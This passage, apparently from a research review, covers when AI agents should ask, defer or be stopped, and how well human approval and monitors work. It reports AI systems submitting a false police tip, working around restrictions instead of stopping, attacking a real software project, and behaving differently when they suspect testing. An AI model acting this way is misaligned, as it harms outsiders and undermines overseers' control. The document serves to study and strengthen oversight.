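| Expected loss and cost of each check (CASEL) | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

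Choosing by uncertainty gave the most runs without an error, but more than twice as many runs with a serious error as either method based on expected loss. CASEL did not reduce harm more than the simpler expected-loss rule, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals, which helps because reviewers have limited time. The type of check also mattered. When CASEL could only verify actions, not test them or ask for approval, 15.5% of runs had a serious error.

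Zhang and colleagues also tried setting a limit on the total expected harm in each run. With the same amount of computing, this raised the share of runs with a serious error to 11.8%. Once a run had reached its limit, the software used its remaining checks on whatever actions came next, including low-risk ones.

These results depend heavily on the simulator. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that verification removes 58% of errors and human approval removes 96%. They also gave irreversible actions much larger losses than other actions, so any method that considered losses was likely to do well.

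### Intervention advantage

The expected-loss rule assumes that a check catches the same share of errors wherever the agent is in its task. In practice, an intervention may work well at one point and be useless at another. Intervention advantage measures the difference directly. For an intervention i and the history h of the run so far, it is

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

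where U is utility, including the cost of intervening. If A is positive, intervening is better than continuing. When several interventions are available, the best choice is the one with the largest positive advantage. The earlier rule is a special case in which the advantage equals (1 − γ)pL − k.

The next table compares three runs, each with a 30% chance that the dose is wrong. Asking a pharmacist counts as a loss of 5 and prevents the loss from a wrong dose if there is still time. That loss is 2 if the wrong dose is in a draft and is corrected later, and 100 if it is in an order that has gone out.

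| Point in the run | Expected loss if the agent continues | Expected loss if it asks | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to save a draft that staff can edit | 0.6 | 5 | −4.4 |
| About to send the order | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| About to close the request, after an order that nobody can recall | 30 | 35 | −5 |

A score for the risk of failure would be 0.3 in all three runs, but asking is worthwhile only in the second. In the first, staff can easily undo a mistake, and in the third, the question comes too late to prevent the loss. Lin and colleagues similarly contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. They add that deferral is most valuable before an irreversible action and may lose value as side effects accumulate.

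A threshold on risk is enough when the only alternative to answering is to abstain and abstaining always carries the same penalty, because the advantage of abstaining then rises with the chance of being wrong. Chow's rule, a classic result on when a classifier should decline to answer, covers this setting. The value of deferring to an expert also depends on the expert. If the pharmacist can see only the same outdated record as the agent, asking takes time and may not prevent the error.

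### Predicting failure or predicting the benefit of help

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of quantity matters. They replayed runs of the household simulation ALFWorld up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Quitting had a utility of zero, and the utility of the other options was the outcome minus penalties for the extra steps and any handover. They then trained small controllers to choose among the three options. Regret is the average utility a controller loses compared with the best option at each point.

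Training a controller to predict the utility of handing over, rather than to predict failure, lowered its regret from 0.513 to 0.094 with the same inputs and type of model. In a second test, mostly at points in the middle of runs, it lowered regret from 0.295 to 0.098.

The failure score was reasonably accurate, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But when it was above 0.7, handing over to the expert was the best choice at 46% of points and quitting was best at 48%. The expert could rescue some of these runs but not others, and the score did not distinguish between the two.

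Recalibration doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the agents' confidence scores but keeps their order. A threshold can therefore select only the same groups of runs as before. Zhang and colleagues cut the scores' calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed the same.

Another test used real handovers to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. When a failure score triggered the handovers, 48% of runs were handed over, and 37% of all runs succeeded.

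The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, and it also depended on the quality of the help. When the expert could take only two or three steps, a controller outperformed one that predicted failure only if it predicted the utility of both continuing and handing over. These games also had no penalty for quitting, whereas an agent that had already sent an order would face one.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

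An intervention can also turn a success into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

If p is the agent's usual failure rate, r the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils, then

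$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is the average intervention advantage when success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. It is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

On HotpotQA, intervening cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the method. GLM-4.7's rate went from 70% to between 67% and 70%. The failure predictor was highly accurate for both models, so its accuracy doesn't explain why MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell so much more.

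On ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time in a 50-task pilot, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning gained 2.8 points. The pilot included few successes, so its estimate of the share spoiled is rough, but the prediction that intervening would help was correct.

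Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment. For an agent whose actions have real effects, the pilot would also need to weight outcomes by harm, because stopping one dangerous order could be worth spoiling ten bookings that would have succeeded, even though the success rate would fall.

### Choosing between asking, searching, acting and committing

A yes-or-no decision about intervening leaves out the choice of what to do instead. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller called SURE-Act that chooses among four options for an agent's next turn:

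- **Ask:** request missing information from the user.
- **Search:** look something up without changing anything.
- **Act reversibly:** make a change that the agent can undo.
- **Commit irreversibly:** make a change that nobody can undo.

They saved 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated phone-assistant tasks. Starting from a copy of each point, they forced the agent to take each available option for one turn and then let it finish as usual, which produced 3,115 outcomes. The agent had the option to commit at only 218 of the points.

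A small language model learned to predict three things about each option, which the controller combined into a utility:

$$Q = P(\text{success}) - \lambda \times \text{cost} - \eta \times P(\text{critical error})$$

Cost covers the agent's questions and tool calls. A critical error occurs when the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Critical errors need a separate term because a run can complete its task and still include one. But Liu and colleagues set both λ, the weight on cost, and η, the weight on critical errors, to 1, so a successful run with a critical error has the same utility as a harmless failure of equal cost. η would have to be far larger for prescriptions.

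SURE-Act brought modest gains on kinds of task absent from training. It raised the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.058 for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 0.022 for one with 8 billion and 0.025 for one with 14 billion. The 95% intervals for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents include zero when they account for differences between kinds of task.

The controller also had to intervene sparingly. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 0.071 on the original kinds of task when it stayed in control for the whole run, but raised the score by 0.034 when it handed control back after making the same choice three times in a row. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act gained 0.028, while a fixed schedule that intervened about as often, always with the same option, gained 0.008. The difference was too uncertain to show that the learned choices helped.

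Another weakness is that the researchers replayed each option only once per decision point. When they repeated the labelling, the best option changed at 345 of 725 points, or 48%. Single replays are especially unreliable for rare harms. If an order is wrong 2% of the time, one replay will show no error 98% of the time, and committing will look like the best choice. A controller could learn the risk by pooling many similar cases, but only if the training data contained enough of these errors.

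Critical errors also became more common with SURE-Act, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the three evaluations with reported figures. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as an improvement in task competence, not safety.

### When a question to the user helps

SURE-Act asked the user a question at only 0.36% of decision points. Liu and colleagues also built 24 pairs of cases in which the same missing fact was available through a search in one case and known only to the user in the other. The controller preferred searching in every case, so it did not adapt to where the information was.

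Asking the user a question is useful only if they are likely to know the answer and it could change what the agent does. Lin and colleagues describe methods that choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, the expected reduction in entropy over what the user might want. The agent asks only if this gain outweighs the downside of asking.

But information gain has to reflect the stakes. Suppose the patient who asks for her "blood pressure pills" is equally likely to mean either of her two medicines, and equally likely to want a reminder in the morning or the evening. Either answer would remove 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If ordering the wrong medicine does 100 units of harm and sending the reminder at the wrong time does 0.5, asking about the medicine prevents an expected 50 units, while asking about the time prevents only 0.25. If each question counts as 1 unit of harm, the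 agent should ask only about the medicine. If the agent is unsure whether the two medicines interact, the stakes are also high, but it should consult a drug database because the patient probably doesn't know.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action. At each step, the model rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in its proposed action. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent asks for clarification. A single confidence score cannot separate the two kinds of doubt, because it could be low either when the request is vague or when a clear task is hard.

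Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. The models' average F1 score, which measured how well their questions matched the incomplete requests, was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score, but the results were uneven. GPT-5.1 asked questions about 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of the household requests it asked about were incomplete. On the shopping tasks, those figures were 11% and 27%.

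Stating the extra number also seemed to distract the agents from their tasks. Average success across all five task sets fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action.

### Failing the task and doing harm

Most of these experiments measured success at a task. An agent can fail without doing harm, and it can do harm while succeeding.

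| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | The correct order reaches the pharmacy | The correct order reaches the pharmacy, but the agent bypassed a required sign-off |
| **Task not completed** | The agent stops and refers the request to a pharmacist | The agent orders the wrong dose |

A score trained to predict task failure would treat the lower left case as bad and the upper right case as good. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common benchmarks reward this mistake. They cite an earlier finding that some graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They use the term "compliance bias" for the resulting incentive to proceed without the necessary information or permission.

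One proposal is that an agent should pause whenever a specific condition for its next action is missing, however confident it is. The missing condition can be a required detail, confirmation of an earlier result, or authorisation. The organisation would set a policy on which tools require authorisation, so the model would not have to judge this from the wording of a request.

Authorisation is the clearest example of why confidence is not enough. The renewal agent could be 99% sure that 10 mg is the right dose, and be correct, but still need a doctor's approval under the clinic's rules. More evidence about the dose would not give it permission. Software can instead check the record for an approval. The rule about earlier results would also help with the duplicate order, because the agent would have to confirm what happened to the first order or refer the case to a person.

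In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing these conditions blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised scenarios was between 75% and 92%, so the safeguard also interfered with some legitimate work. The safeguard depends on someone writing the right conditions in advance, but it doesn't require a model to detect its own errors.

### A false police tip

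Two incidents from 2026 show why the score should measure harm directly. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Before the model submitted the form, an overseer needed an estimate of the expected harm to outsiders and of whether anyone had authorised the model to contact the police. A score for whether the model would complete its task could not have measured this danger, because the submission affected people outside the task whether or not it helped the model finish. The actual harm was small, but it is a poor guide to the expected harm, because the police could have spent time investigating the tip.

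Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers a wider set of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Getting past a restriction can count as progress in a task-success score, but it should raise an unauthorised-action score.

### An attack the model called harmful

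In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, which says no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked, yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

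Asking a model whether an action is harmful may show that it can recognise the harm without showing what it will do. An evaluation should score the probability that the model takes the harmful action in a given situation, and the best evidence of that is the action it proposes there. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may not carry over fully to real use.

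A model's stated choice sometimes predicts its action. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In one test, the model chose between the two options with a single token before making a tool call. The probabilities for that token predicted the tool call almost perfectly.

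The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Jaipersaud and Creager's model had to choose what to do immediately before acting, while the institute asked its model separately whether an attack would be harmful. The studies also used different models, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

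$$P(\text{harmful action}) = P(\text{reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{chooses harm} \mid \text{reaches a decision})$$

A model with a harmful-action rate of 5% might reach the decision in every run and choose harm 5% of the time, or reach it in only 10% of runs and choose harm in half of those. In the simulated agent tasks, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. A more capable agent might reach the decision more often, so its harmful-action rate could rise even if its preferences stayed the same.

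## What human reviewers can use

The expected-loss example assumed that a pharmacist's check catches 90% of errors. Real reviewers often catch far fewer, and the share they catch depends partly on what information they see and how often someone asks them to check.

### Highlighting words, steps and whole answers

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 30 programmers corrected flawed code written by OpenAI's Codex model. The test compared plain code with code that highlighted either the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability or the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. Highlighting likely edits made the programmers faster and their edits more targeted, while highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit.

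In one example, the code contained a 1 that should have been −1. The edit-based highlight marked the line with the error, while the probability-based highlight marked the function's name, which was improbable only because many other names would have worked just as well.

However, the edit predictions had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code beforehand, and scored each token by the share who changed it. The result therefore shows how useful very good highlights can be, but it doesn't show how well a method would work on new code.

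*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* directly compares three units of uncertainty. In its experiment, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw shading on uncertain words, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or one score for the whole answer.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
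|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't significantly improve their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The diagram of reasoning steps, the display closest to claim scores, discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. The score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers but didn't change what they did.

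This is evidence against assuming that finer displays make people more careful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design. The scores were uncalibrated, and the participants struggled to judge medical claims even when they searched for evidence. The programmers were able to recognise and fix a highlighted error, and a pharmacist with the patient's record open could do the same with a highlighted dose.

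Agent runs are harder to read than single answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. Summarising the steps shortened the lists but could hide errors in how the agent carried them out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews research on this problem, cites an error-finding interface that raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

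*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result. Eight participants answered 93% of questions about an agent's run correctly when using its display, compared with 80% when using an ordinary one, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. But most of the questions were about what the agent had done, such as which files it had produced, rather than whether it had made a mistake.

### How people answer requests for approval

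Many agents ask for permission before they act instead of showing an uncertainty score. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

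Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupt at dangerous moments. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

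To measure how well people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user reviews the actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

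The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without interruption. Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but he worries more about malicious instructions hidden in the content an agent reads.

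Independent evidence also suggests that approval requests often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without showing its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine even though the script could contain anything.

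### Two irreversible actions out of 200

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a run and two of them (1%) are irreversible, which is close to the 0.8% Anthropic estimated from about a million tool calls. Suppose also that each irreversible action has a 2% chance of being wrong, like the pharmacy order in the expected-loss example.

A reviewer who approves every action would see a wrong irreversible action about once in 25 runs, or once in 5,000 requests. Approving without reading would almost always turn out well, so the reviewer would get little warning that the habit was dangerous. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, one request in 50 would be for a wrong action.

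Approving all 200 requests at ten seconds each also takes the reviewer 33 minutes, while spending five minutes on each of the two irreversible actions would take ten minutes.

The testers' results give a rough idea of the effect on safety. If a dangerous action is equally likely to come anywhere in the run, and the catch rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, the chance of catching it is

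$$0.25 \times 0.17 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

A reviewer who saw only two requests would have a 17% chance of catching a dangerous action. That is double the rate with 200 requests, but the reviewer would still miss 83% of dangerous actions, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

Whether reviewers can use a request also depends on what it shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most requests in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. A useful request to approve the lisinopril order would show the patient's current dose next to the ordered one, along with any earlier order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable, so this request should also say whether the pharmacy can cancel the order.

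An experiment with everyday tasks supports the view that asking for approval less often is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only the requests that a model passed on, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action.

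| Method | Requests per person | Unassigned actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received fewer requests than the group that had to review every action, but they were not more careful. They approved 67% of the unassigned actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group.

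The day may have been too short to cause fatigue, and some participants may have been happy with the $12 travel insurance that the assistant bought without being told to. The comparison with the rules group is also weaker because Yan assigned all the later recruits to it.

A system that asks reviewers only about dangerous actions must also identify those actions. Yan separately tested a model that classified tools by their descriptions. When each kind of action had a "never" rule, the software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, although the test deliberately included ambiguous tools. If an agent has only a few tools, a fixed policy on which ones require approval avoids much of this problem.

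Some products already vary oversight with the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

### Actions, plans and finished runs

A person can approve each action, approve a plan before the agent starts, or review the finished run. The table shows whether each kind of review could catch the four prescription failures.

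| Failure | Each action | Plan | Finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in the summary | Yes, if the reviewer checks the record | No, the summary doesn't exist yet | Yes, but a doctor may already have relied on it |
| Wrong dose in the order | Yes, if the request shows the current dose | Only if the plan states the dose | Yes, but the order has gone out |
| Duplicate order | Only if the request shows the first order | No, the time-out hasn't happened yet | Yes, but both orders have gone out |
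| Missing allergy | Only if the reviewer checks the record | Only if the plan leaves out the allergy check | Yes, if the reviewer checks the record |

A misunderstood request or a missing step is easiest to correct when a person reviews the plan, because the agent hasn't acted yet. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions, but some of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach. The agent may also go beyond the approved plan. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do without breaking any permission rule. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends several forms of oversight, including a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation when the next step is irreversible.

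A person has the most evidence when reviewing a finished run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained information before the failure that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. About 63% of all the failed runs therefore contained a warning that the agents didn't act on but a careful reader could have used. The reader would have to find it in a long record, though, and the most reliable run-level scores tend to come near the end of the run.

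Review at the end can still prevent harm if the result waits for approval. Coding agents often submit changes that a person must accept before they become part of the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

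Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But they did not measure code quality directly. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop.

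These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

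Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify whether people should review each action, a plan or a finished run. The only unit it names is an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a face match. At least two qualified people must each verify the identification separately before the organisation using the system acts on it, though uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

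This flexibility lets a clinic concentrate its checks on orders, but parts of the article offer little protection against irreversible actions. A pharmacist can't reverse an order that nobody can recall, and a stop button helps only before the order goes out. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough. Many participants in the medical experiment knew that AI makes mistakes, and some checked its answers carefully and still got them wrong.

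Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the 200-action example supports skipping approval for the 198 actions that someone can undo, but not for the other two.
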